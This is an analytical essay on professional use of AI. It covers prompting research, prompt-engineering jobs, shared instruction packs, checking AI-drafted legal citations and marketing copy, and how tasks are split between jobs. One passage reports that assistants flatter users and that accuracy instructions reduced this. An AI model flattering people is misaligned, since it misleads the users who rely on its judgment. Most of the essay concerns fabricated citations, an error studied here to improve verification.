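In *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested whether politeness improves an AI's answers. They put 198 very hard science questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, asking each question 100 times with each wording. Across all the questions, whether the prompt began with "Please" or "I order you to" made almost no difference. On single questions, though, GPT-4o's share of right answers differed by as much as 60 percentage points between the two wordings, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it. This may be why so many people believe in such tricks. A person who tries one on a single question can see a real improvement that does not carry over to the next.

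Specifying the answer's format did make GPT-4o more consistent. Without a sentence specifying the format, the share of questions it got right all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points. The difference disappeared when a question counted as right if more than half the answers were correct. Consistency matters to a team that produces the same kind of document every day.

Other popular tricks have worked no better than politeness. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, threats and offers of a tip did not significantly improve results on hard tests, and expert personas did not reliably make answers more accurate. Asking the AI to think step by step brings modest average gains with models that do not reason before answering, but reasoning models gain very little from it and take 20% to 80% longer. Sun (2024) had already found in *Do Advanced Language Models Eliminate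 the Need for Prompt Engineering* that, in software work, techniques developed for earlier models could help newer ones less or even hinder them.

The most recent test separates the effects of wording and information more clearly. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, as when sorting contract clauses by type. Bodner screened 60 techniques on one such model, Jev, and tested the main ones on other models and on 12 datasets, including one of legal clauses. Personas, politeness and capital letters changed Jev's accuracy by less than two points. Adding correctly labelled examples similar to the text being classified generally raised its accuracy by 6 to 11 points, although some other models did not benefit. One-line descriptions of the options added 11 to 25 points when the options had vague or invented names, and almost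 nothing when the names were clear.

These models sort text rather than write it, so the figures may not apply to drafting. But the pattern also appears in subjective tasks. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), prompts with examples were the best or joint best for seven of eight models at judging politeness and for seven at judging offensiveness. Personas often made the results worse.

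A short instruction can have a large effect if it changes what the AI has to do. *FIGS* (2026) tested four current assistants with three differently worded instructions to be accurate, and all three cut flattery, by 22 to 65 points. A lawyer who wants to know what is wrong with a clause can therefore ask for that plainly, without worrying much about the phrasing.

That does not mean a prompt should contain everything. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks, including writing product descriptions, and left some out of each prompt. In 41% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 71% for format requirements but only 23% for conditional ones, which apply only in particular circumstances. Yet stating more requirements also made the models worse at following them, with accuracy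 falling by up to 19%. These were models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably cope better with long prompts. Still, the results suggest that professionals should give conditional requirements priority over format. Without being told, the AI will probably put a summary at the top, but it is much less likely to leave the lotion out of the 24-hour claim.

### Adapting to a better model

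Prompts might matter less if models keep improving. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, using two experiments with 3,750 people in total. In one, participants wrote prompts for an image generator to copy a target image as closely as possible. In the other, they used prompts to design a logo from a short brief. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts and was randomly assigned, without knowing it, to OpenAI's older DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with another AI model secretly rewriting the prompts.

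People with the newer model did better at both tasks and wrote prompts about a quarter longer. To find out how much the prompts had contributed, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. In the copying task, the newer model accounted for about half of the gain and people's changes to their prompts for the other half. In the logo task, the model accounted for 93% of the gain, and the contribution of the prompts was too small to distinguish from zero. Automatic rewriting of the prompts cut the gain in copying by 58% and made no significant difference to the logos.

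Drafting to a playbook resembles the copying task, because the target is definite but must be described to the AI. A rewriting tool that embellishes the prompt may move the draft away from that target. Thinking up a campaign is closer to designing a logo. The product page is a mix of both, since its claims are fixed but its tone is fairly open. These comparisons are loose, because the experiments used old image generators and an AI model judged the logos.

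The participants were also ordinary members of the public, and they learned to write better prompts in one short session without training. This suggests that general prompting ability is not scarce enough to count as expertise.

### What happened to the prompt engineer

The labour market briefly treated writing instructions for AI as expertise. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2023 "prompt engineer" looked like a new career, with salaries of up to $200,000 and no coding required. Searches for such roles on the job site Indeed peaked in April of that year. Korn Ferry's *The Hottest Job of the Year Goes Cold* reports that when Microsoft later asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering, prompt engineer came second from bottom.

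*The Prompt Report* (2024) recommended that prompt engineers, who know how to coax a model, work with domain experts, who know what the output should be like and why. As models came to need less coaxing, prompt engineers had less to contribute to that partnership. OpenAI now publishes a prompting guide for everyday users that tells them to start with the result they want, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*.

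Allison Shrivastava, an economist at Indeed whose comments TechSpot summarises, says that in job postings employers usually folded prompt engineering into jobs such as machine learning engineer or automation architect. Related technical roles have grown. Active listings mentioning forward-deployed engineers, who adapt AI systems to a particular customer's work, rose from about 300 in 2022 and 2023 to more than 5,000 by early 2026, according to LinkUp's *Inside the AI Revolution*.

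The evidence that prompting has become part of ordinary professional jobs is weaker. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that 4.2% of postings mentioned AI at the end of 2025, a record. PYMNTS's *AI Is Coming for Your Job Title* reports that such postings had risen 134% since February 2020, while postings overall had risen 6%. But the count includes jobs building AI and does not show whether employers want someone who can write good prompts. Most postings don't mention AI, perhaps because employers don't want the skill, or because they assume that applicants have it or will pick it up. The new AI-related tasks that Danish workers reported are better evidence than the postings, though they too cover much more than prompting.

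This suggests that the general part of the skill spread too widely to support a separate, well-paid job. The part that remains valuable in the two prompts above is knowledge of contracts and cosmetics, which lawyers and marketers already had.

### Instructions that a team shares

Most of a lawyer's liability prompt applies to every contract for the same client, and only the facts of the deal change. Teams therefore keep the reusable part in a shared file, which the AI reads together with a few lines about the new matter. *Context Engineering* (2026) describes this move from writing single prompts to maintaining the AI's information, though it still treats competent prompting as a baseline skill. Law firms can also build clause libraries. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes one that collects approved terms from past contracts for the AI to consult when it compares a new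 contract with the template.

Instructions for AI agents usually come in a folder, sometimes with templates, scripts and worked examples, which the agent opens when needed. The industry calls these folders "skills", but "instruction packs" avoids confusion with human skill. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these packs on 87 tasks with 18 combinations of model and agent software. Packs written by people with relevant experience raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 12.6 percentage points for office work and 24.1 for media and content production, though the latter had only five tasks. Law was not among the eight fields tested. Packs with no more than three modules did better than larger ones.

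Zhang and Long (2026) audited the benchmark in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* and calculated an average gain of 17.6 points by their own method. The gain was still substantial, at 15.3 points, after they removed three cases with grading problems.

When Li and colleagues had agents write their own packs and then use them, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no pack, partly because the packs contained confidently stated mistakes. This is good evidence that the human knowledge mattered, but *Skill∞* (2026) has since weakened it. That study automatically improved packs from a generic starting point and reached a pass rate of 60.7%, against 56.4% for the human-written ones. However, an automatic method needs some way to tell a better attempt from a worse one. The benchmark's tasks come with pass-or-fail tests, but a liability clause has none until a lawyer decides what a good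 one must contain.

Shared instructions don't help if they repeat what the AI can find out for itself. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the files that software teams write to introduce coding agents to a project. The files did not significantly raise the success rate, and they increased costs by more than 20%. Human-written files did better than AI-written ones, and the paper recommends including only what is particular to the project. A law firm following this advice would leave out the definition of an indemnity but include the rule that a particular client never accepts an uncapped one.

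Shared files also go out of date as the models change. Yang and colleagues found that after a model update, accuracy was almost twice as likely to drop sharply on requirements missing from the prompt as on stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 14% less likely to mention customer support in product descriptions, and a team that had never asked for it would have had no reason to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over everything from older prompts, because detailed directions that earlier models needed can make the newer model's answers mechanical. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* admits that the company's instructions for its own coding agent had become too restrictive and sometimes contradicted each other.

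The facts in the files also go out of date. When Bodner gave Jev last year's proportions of different types of consumer complaint, it was 11.5 points less accurate than with the current ones. Wrong examples also reduce accuracy. With 30% of the examples mislabelled, Jev lost 7 points and six other models lost an average of 12.6, and four of those six did worse than with no examples at all. A clause library is vulnerable to this problem because signed contracts contain terms that the client accepted only after losing the argument. If nobody marks them as concessions, the AI will offer them to the next buyer as the client's normal position.

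In large libraries, the agent may also open the wrong instructions. *SkillJuror* (2026) cites research that traces failures there to such selection errors as well as to the amount of text.

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide for developers, recommends treating prompts like software, with numbered versions, a review of each change, tests before release and a way to restore the previous version. A legal or marketing team can do much the same without programmers by putting one person in charge of the playbook, dating every entry and rerunning a set of old files with known good answers whenever the playbook or the model changes.

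Those tests will not catch an error in the playbook if the known good answers contain it too. A wrong cap in the playbook goes into every contract until somebody notices, whereas a lawyer who misremembers the cap gets one contract wrong. The playbook error is also harder to notice, because all the drafts match and a reviewer who checks them against the playbook will approve them. Somebody has to check the playbook against its sources from time to time, comparing the cap with the client's current insurance policy and the law, and each face cream claim with the test results behind it.

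## Checking what the AI produces

A checking procedure settles in advance which parts of the output someone must check, who does it, which source they compare it with, and when they may stop. An instruction to "check the draft" leaves almost all of this to the reader. For the refrigeration contract, the lawyer might compare each sub-clause with section 7 of the playbook, ask a colleague to compare the cap with the client's insurance policy, and reread the indemnity in clause 12. For a court brief, the source is the text of every decision it cites.

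AI output has to be checked against a source that is not itself AI output. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented. In one case, a plaintiff in Indiana who had no lawyer cited a case that did not exist. The court allowed the plaintiff to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more invented material.

### Mistakes that a checker can look up

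Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates errors of commission (something wrong in the output, such as a misquoted judgment) from errors of omission (something missing from it, such as a binding decision).

A checker can find errors of commission by checking what the AI wrote against the sources. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types. For each type, the table adds what the check involves and who could do it.

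| Mistake | What to compare | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | The reference with a case-law database | Anyone with access |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | The name with the case the database returns | Anyone with access |
| The page number is wrong | The cited page with the point it should support | A careful assistant |
| The quotation differs from the judgment | The two texts, word by word | A careful assistant |
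| The case does not support the argument | The draft's sentence with the court's reasoning | Someone with legal training |

Invented cases get the most attention, but they are the easiest to catch. A filing that misdescribes a real case is harder to catch, because a quick search will find the case. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist. The lawyer filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

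AI can introduce errors even when a lawyer starts from real cases. A lawyer in Kentucky researched the law, then entered the cases into ChatGPT and asked it to highlight favourable arguments. By Charlotin's count, the filing contained three invented cases and two misdescribed ones.

Lawyers need to check the facts an AI produces as well as the law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT invented police testimony in that appeal. Finding the error required reading the trial record, because a case-law database would not have shown it.

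### Mistakes that leave nothing to look up

A memo can cite 20 real cases, describe all of them accurately and still be wrong because it omits a later decision that changed the law. Williams concludes that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do, so even a careful review of the output cannot rule one out. One New York judge identified a common version, "jurisdictional slippage", in which AI-generated filings omit decisions of the appellate court that binds the judge.

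Lawyers can sometimes check an AI's work by redoing only part of it. Before a trial, they often have to find the relevant documents in a large collection, and for more than a decade courts have accepted software that does the sorting. In a made-up example, the software sorts 10,000 documents and discards 8,000 as irrelevant. A lawyer reads a random 500 of the discarded documents, a sixteenth of them, and finds five that matter. That suggests the software missed about 80, although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere between about 25 and 190.

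Williams points out that this method depends on having a fixed set of documents. A legal memo has no set of discarded cases to sample from. A lawyer can instead research one of the memo's five legal questions from scratch, and do the same for the other four if something important turns up. This check provides weaker evidence than the document sample because the five questions may differ in difficulty.

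A quicker method is for the lawyer to list the points and authorities the draft should contain before reading it. This only works for somebody who knows the field. A new lawyer would write a short list, and the AI's memo would probably cover everything on it even if it missed important points.

### When to stop checking

Even a small error rate adds up over a document. If a memo has 20 citations and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67% (0.98²⁰), so the chance of at least one error is about 33%.

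Checking only some of the citations helps less than one might expect. If the lawyer checks ten and finds nothing wrong, there is still an 18% chance of an error among the other ten. The lawyer has to check 18 to get that chance below 5%. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) analyses this problem with a Bayesian model, which updates a probability as evidence comes in. The paper measures the "predictive value of pass", which is how far a successful partial check justifies confidence in the whole document. In the model, that value falls as documents get longer if the amount of checking stays the same. For example, ten clean checks on a memo with 40 citations leave a 45% chance of an error.

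In their model, partial checks are also especially unreliable when errors are rare. If four of the 20 citations are wrong, a random sample of five will include at least one of them 72% of the time. If only one is wrong, the sample will miss it 75% of the time. A more accurate AI system produces fewer faulty memos, but spot checks are then a poor way to find them.

How much to check should depend on how serious an error would be. One invented case in a court filing can lead to a sanction, so lawyers have little choice but to check every citation. For an internal note on whether a claim is worth pursuing, a lawyer might check only nine of 20 citations. If each has an estimated 2% chance of being wrong, that leaves about a 20% chance that at least one bad citation remains. If one of the nine is wrong, the lawyer should check the rest, because the 2% estimate was probably too low.

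### Appropriate reliance

How much checking a draft needs also depends on the checker's skill. Researchers who study how people use computers use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams explains that measuring it requires knowing both how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

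If AI drafts 100 clauses and 80 are good, a reviewer who approves everything accepts all the good clauses but catches none of the 20 bad ones. A reviewer who rewrites everything catches all the bad clauses but saves no time. A third reviewer approves 76 of the good clauses (95%) and catches 15 of the bad ones (75%). The other five bad clauses get through, making up about one in 16 of those approved.

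A firm could measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known mistakes in old files and counting how many the reviewers find. It cannot work out the rate from the number of drafts they approve, because calculating it requires knowing where the errors are.

### What courts and professional rules require

*Mata v. Avianca* made lawyers aware of the problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts how Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The judge wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

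The American Bar Association responded in 2024 with ethics guidance, Formal Opinion 512, which advises lawyers to understand the capabilities and limitations of any AI tool they use and to verify its output. The amount of verification depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may do less if earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

The New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the state's court rules, effective June 1, 2026. Part 161 allows lawyers and parties to use AI in court papers without disclosing it. Individual judges may adopt a model rule that requires anyone who files a paper prepared with AI, including people without a lawyer, to review it carefully and ensure that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing the paper,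 they certify that they have done so.

The model rule addresses fabrication, so a filing that leaves out the controlling decision could comply with it, although the lawyer's general duty of competence would still apply. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions stricter rules in another state, which require filings to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Those rules also cover misquotation, but not omission.

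Court decisions about fabricated material have multiplied. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in Charlotin's database in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By November 2026, the total was above 2,000, according to Hicks. Most involve people representing themselves. But *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a count from the same database by the software vendor Vaquill AI, found that American decisions involving a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October.

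Far more people now use AI, so these figures do not show that lawyers have become more careless. Williams cites a sample of 1,600 federal complaints in which the share of text that a detector flagged as AI-written rose from about 1% in 2023 to about 18% in 2026. The database also leaves out every invented case that no judge noticed.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that sanctions keep lawyers checking because failing to check costs them more than checking does. Fines alone are probably too small to do this. Suppose two hours of checking costs $600, a third of unchecked filings contain an error, and the fine is $3,000. The fine alone then makes checking worthwhile only if judges catch at least 60% of the errors. Other penalties are much heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal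 judge in New York imposed case-terminating sanctions on a lawyer, who was later ordered to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

Courts have also had to decide who was responsible for checking AI output. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules. One of them, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge fined only the other two. A procedure that makes someone responsible for checking AI output therefore needs to allow them enough time to do it.

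### How often legal AI is wrong

Opinion 512 allows lighter checking where testing supports it, so lawyers need to know how often their tools go wrong. The most widely quoted figures come from Magesh and colleagues, whose study Williams cites. They found that legal research products that look up real documents before answering gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Opinion 512 cited the study in July 2024, before the article came out in 2025, so the tools tested are more than two years old. In another early study, general-purpose models did worse, answering 58% to 82% of questions about case law incorrectly.

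Newer models do not necessarily invent fewer citations. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked more than 8,000 citations and counted one as fabricated if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

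For a memo with 20 citations, those last two rates mean a 22% and a 74% chance of at least one fabrication. The total risk of error is higher in both cases, because Liu and colleagues did not count real cases that the model had misdescribed. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to verify. The test did not include any 2026 models or paid legal software.

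*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with the office that represents poor defendants in New Jersey. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to Google's NotebookLM, which had a small set of relevant briefs to draw on, and 66% of the answers had problems. Some had invented or wrong references, some missed legal nuances, and others were incomplete, wordy or off the point. These problems differ a great deal in seriousness, so the 66%, though higher, is not comparable with the fabrication rates.

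AI can also do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added AI-written case summaries, and asked models to find the faulty citations. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of them. It was reliable on non-existent cases but caught only 53% of wrong page numbers. If a lawyer used such a tool on the 20-citation memo and correctly resolved everything it flagged, the chance of a remaining error would fall from 33% to about 6%. However, Williams notes that the most sensitive detector in the study flagged more correct citations than wrong ones. About a quarter of the citations in that test were faulty, so in a memo where only 2% are faulty, nearly every flag it raised would be a false alarm.

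Williams argues that nobody has the evidence the rules depend on, except for sorting documents for trial. The studies cover particular tools at particular times, and they don't measure how serious the errors are or how easily a reviewer would spot them. Testing a tool on short summaries gives a lawyer no basis for trusting it with a long argument, and the model may change after the test.

### The verification-value paradox

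If lawyers have to check everything, AI may not save them any time. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more its output needs to be checked by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Yuvaraj bases this on AI's inability to tell whether its statements are true, users' inability to see how it reached them, and lawyers' duties of honesty, especially towards courts. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis in a shorter article for the public, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*.

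A worked example shows when the hypothesis holds. A research memo takes 300 minutes by hand, half of it spent finding and reading the law. AI drafts the memo in 20 minutes with 20 citations, and the lawyer takes six minutes to check each one. The total is 140 minutes, less than half the original time. But checking the citations doesn't show what the AI left out. If the lawyer has to repeat the 150 minutes of research to find that, the total is 290 minutes, a saving of only ten.

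| Work on the memo | Minutes |
|---|---|
| By hand | 300 |
| AI draft, every citation checked | 140 |
| AI draft, every citation checked, one of five questions researched again | 170 |
| AI draft, every citation checked, all the research repeated | 290 |

Checking the citations therefore doesn't produce the paradox by itself, because it would have to take 14 minutes per citation, or cover 47 citations at six minutes each, to use up all the time saved. A search for omissions can use up almost all of it. A faster model would make little difference in either case, since even an instant draft would save only another 20 minutes.

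*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, rejects the idea altogether. The critic argues that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so checking AI is part of the job, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The critic also complains that Yuvaraj has no data on how long checking takes. This is fair, but the critic has no timings either. Researchers have, however, timed law students working with AI.

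Comparing AI to a junior colleague is useful, but it changes the estimate of how much time AI saves. A partner who reviews a junior's memo doesn't usually repeat the research, because the partner knows the junior's record and can ask what the junior searched for and did not find. The partner has no comparable record for AI on the task at hand. If the partner checks both memos in the same way, AI saves the junior's time, which may or may not be good for the junior.

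A reader replying to the critique pointed out that a lawyer can spend a long time trying to confirm that an invented case does not exist, and that lawyers must check for what AI omits as much as what it includes. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal, writing in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), takes a middle position, arguing that verification is a light burden for low-stakes tasks and a heavy one for core legal work.

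The worked example supports Vickery's position, but it also suggests that the time saved depends on who is checking. A specialist who would notice a missing leading case at a glance might need 15 minutes to look for omissions, and would finish the task in 155. A lawyer new to the field has to repeat the research and saves almost no time. If so, AI research is most useful to people who already have the expertise. The example assumes that specialists do notice omissions. When lawyers can't be confident of that, they have other choices, and Williams lists several, including declining the task, doing it without AI, and using AI only for the parts they can verify.

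### Advertisements can be tested, but claims cannot

Marketers can check some AI output by testing it on customers, which lawyers can't do. A flaw in a contract may not show up until a dispute years later. An advertiser can show each of two headlines for the face cream to 5,000 customers and count the orders. If one brings 100 orders and the other 130, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20, so the advertiser can conclude that the second headline is probably better without having to explain why.

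But the test counts orders, and a false claim can bring in orders. "Cures dry skin" may well sell more cream than "hydrates for up to 24 hours", in which case the test will select the version that could get the company into trouble. If AI writes 50 versions and each has a 2% chance of containing an unsupported claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one does. Somebody therefore has to compare the claims with the approved list before any customer sees them. A careful assistant can do most of this, but noticing a missing condition, such as that the 24-hour claim applies only to the cream, requires already knowing about the condition.

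A person also needs to check that the AI's copy fits the brand. A headline that emphasises a discount may win a one-week test but gradually persuade customers that an expensive cream is a cheap one, which the test is too short to detect.

The verification-value paradox also arises in marketing when the AI produces many versions of the same piece. At three minutes each, reading 50 versions takes two and a half hours. The marketer can avoid most of this by keeping the approved claims word for word and letting the AI vary only the headline and the pictures. The claims then need checking only once, and the rest is quick to check.

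### How well people catch AI mistakes

All of this assumes that people notice errors when they look. Experiments suggest that they often don't, and that experience gives only partial protection.

The clearest comparison of experts and novices comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced radiologists classified 80% of scans correctly and the very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20% and 46%. The very experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but they still misclassified more than half of those scans.

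Management consultants also did worse when AI misled them. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) had 758 consultants work either with GPT-4 or without AI. On a business problem chosen because the AI would probably get it wrong, those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer, even though they were skilled enough to solve it without help.

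Neither experiment involved lawyers, and both used AI that is now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to catch. A reviewer who has approved 50 good drafts in a row has less reason to read the next one carefully.

Most of the evidence from law comes from cases where the mistakes were caught. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly said they did not know AI could invent cases, or had mistaken it for a commercial database like Westlaw. Fewer lawyers can credibly claim this now. Liu and colleagues found others who blamed lack of time. Judges have made the same mistake. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) recounts how a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained made-up quotations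 and misdescribed rulings.

People without legal training have less knowledge to check AI's answers against. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts on Reddit of people who had used AI for legal advice. A minority had compared answers from several AI models or asked other users before acting. Most accounts mentioned no checking, though some of those people may have checked without saying so. Sounding like a lawyer is a poor reason to trust AI advice, because AI does that more reliably than it gets the law right.

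### Review designs that help

A written policy offers little protection by itself. Williams describes a Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm required independent verification of AI output. The policy did not specify how much verification that tool and task needed. A procedure that requires the checker to open each decision, find the passage and record the page is harder to complete without actually checking.

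Warnings also have limited value. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people estimation problems and reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. People answered alone, then saw AI advice and could change their answers. The researchers tried adding a disclaimer, highlighting the uncertain parts, or leaving the answer implicit. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not lead people to rely on the advice more appropriately, because they did not get better at telling good advice from bad.

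Sources are more useful than explanations for checking an AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made them rely more on the AI's answers, whether those were right or wrong. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones. A lawyer could ask the AI to quote the relevant passage of each judgment beside the sentence that cites it, then compare the quotation with the original, since the AI can invent quotations too.

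Another approach is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People liked the most effective designs least, so staff who can choose how they review will probably choose a weaker method. A lawyer can decide first by listing the expected points and authorities before opening the draft, which is also the easiest way to look for omissions.

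The New Jersey defenders' office instead changed what the AI produced. After the disappointing test of NotebookLM, Stammbach and colleagues built a search tool over 2,896 briefs that the office's lawyers had written in the previous 25 years. The AI finds relevant paragraphs and summarises each brief's issue and facts, but it does not write arguments or supply citations. Of the paragraphs defenders rated, they judged 66% relevant. Reading an irrelevant paragraph wastes a few seconds, which is less serious than an invented citation that could damage a client's case. The tool can still miss a useful brief, and the defender would have no way of telling.

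## Deciding which jobs the remaining tasks belong to

In the refrigeration contract, AI drafts the liability clause, and a lawyer instructs it and checks the result. Somebody still has to find out what the client wants, negotiate with the supermarket's lawyer and collect the signatures. The firm can leave these tasks with the lawyer who used to do the drafting, split them between a lawyer and an assistant, or give them to a partner who now has time for them. That choice affects how many people the firm employs, what they need to know and what they earn.

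### Specialisation and the cost of handing work over

Splitting a job saves money because an employer pays an expert the same hourly rate even for work that needs no expertise. It also costs money, because whoever takes over has to learn what has already happened. Demirer and colleagues give the example of wiping the board during a lecture. A cleaner would be cheaper, but the lecture would have to stop while somebody fetched one, so the professor does it.

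The effort of handing work over also limits how narrow a speciality can become. In *May Your Job Be Messy*, Coy reports the economist Luis Garicano's extreme example of a historian who knows only May 13, 1775. However deep that historian's knowledge, it would not justify the effort of coordinating with the specialists on May 12 and May 14.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) models the trade-off in dividing tasks between jobs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so routine work is expensive when an expert does it. But a worker who takes over someone else's work has to reconstruct the context. In the model, AI can change how tasks are grouped into jobs by reducing the context lost in handovers, without automating any task.

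Suppose a contract needs two hours of negotiation by a senior lawyer, who costs $200 an hour. It also needs three hours of work on the schedules (the lists of prices, sites and dates at the back), which a junior could do for $100 an hour. The junior would first need four hours to read the correspondence.

| What AI does | Senior does everything | Senior and junior share the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $1,100 |
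| Briefs the junior, who catches up in one hour | $1,000 | $800 |
| Fills in the schedules, which take half an hour to check | $500 | $850 |
| Both | $500 | $550 |

Without AI, keeping the work in one job is cheaper. When AI briefs the junior, splitting the work is cheaper, even though people still do all the negotiating and schedules. But if AI can then fill in the schedules too, the firm saves $50 by giving all the remaining work back to the senior lawyer. This is one way to arrive at Gans's uncomfortable result that protecting the top job can eliminate the less expert job that used to include the automated task. The saving is small, and a firm short of senior time would probably keep the junior.

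The kind of tool also matters. In Gans's model, automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface, and can widen it if running the machine takes the worker's own knowledge of the context. A program that fills in schedules from a form has a standard interface. The liability prompt is closer to the second kind of tool, because only someone who knew the client could have written it. Demirer and colleagues also find that AI makes both broad jobs and handovers cheaper, so theory alone cannot predict whether jobs will widen or narrow.

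### Weak and strong bundles

Economists call the tasks in one job a bundle. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) classifies bundles by how much it costs to break them up. It models a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can use AI to assist a worker who keeps both tasks, or let AI do its task alone and employ a person only for the other.

In a weak bundle, where the tasks are easy to separate, AI takes over the task and the job narrows. Workers as a group then lose out if demand is inelastic enough, meaning that customers, like the company that needs only forty supply contracts a year, don't buy much more when the price falls. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reassigned separately, so AI improves the worker's performance without replacing the worker, which protects both the job and the worker's share of the revenue.

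In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano says one condition for a strong bundle of tasks is that somebody has to take responsibility for the whole. If AI drafts a document that a person signs and something goes wrong, clients and regulators want to know who is liable, and it may be impossible to separate the AI's contribution from the person's.

Another condition is that doing one task makes a person better at the next. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code but the programmer is half as productive at debugging code they didn't write, debugging fills the whole day and AI saves no time. A lawyer who negotiates from a contract that AI drafted could have the same problem.

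Tasks may also share context that is hard to pass on, especially when nobody knows which task will come next. Garicano describes a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs human agents. A routine call can turn delicate at any moment, and a manager there said switching between AI and people would cost too much.

Unpredictable work alone does not protect a job. Coy reports Garicano's warning that a receptionist's day is unpredictable but not intellectually difficult, so a kiosk may still replace the receptionist.

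Liability rules protect fewer jobs than they seem to. Someone has to sign the contract, but that person need not have drafted it or gathered the facts. If AI can write the drafts that three associates used to write, and one partner can sign them all, the rules protect only the partner's job.

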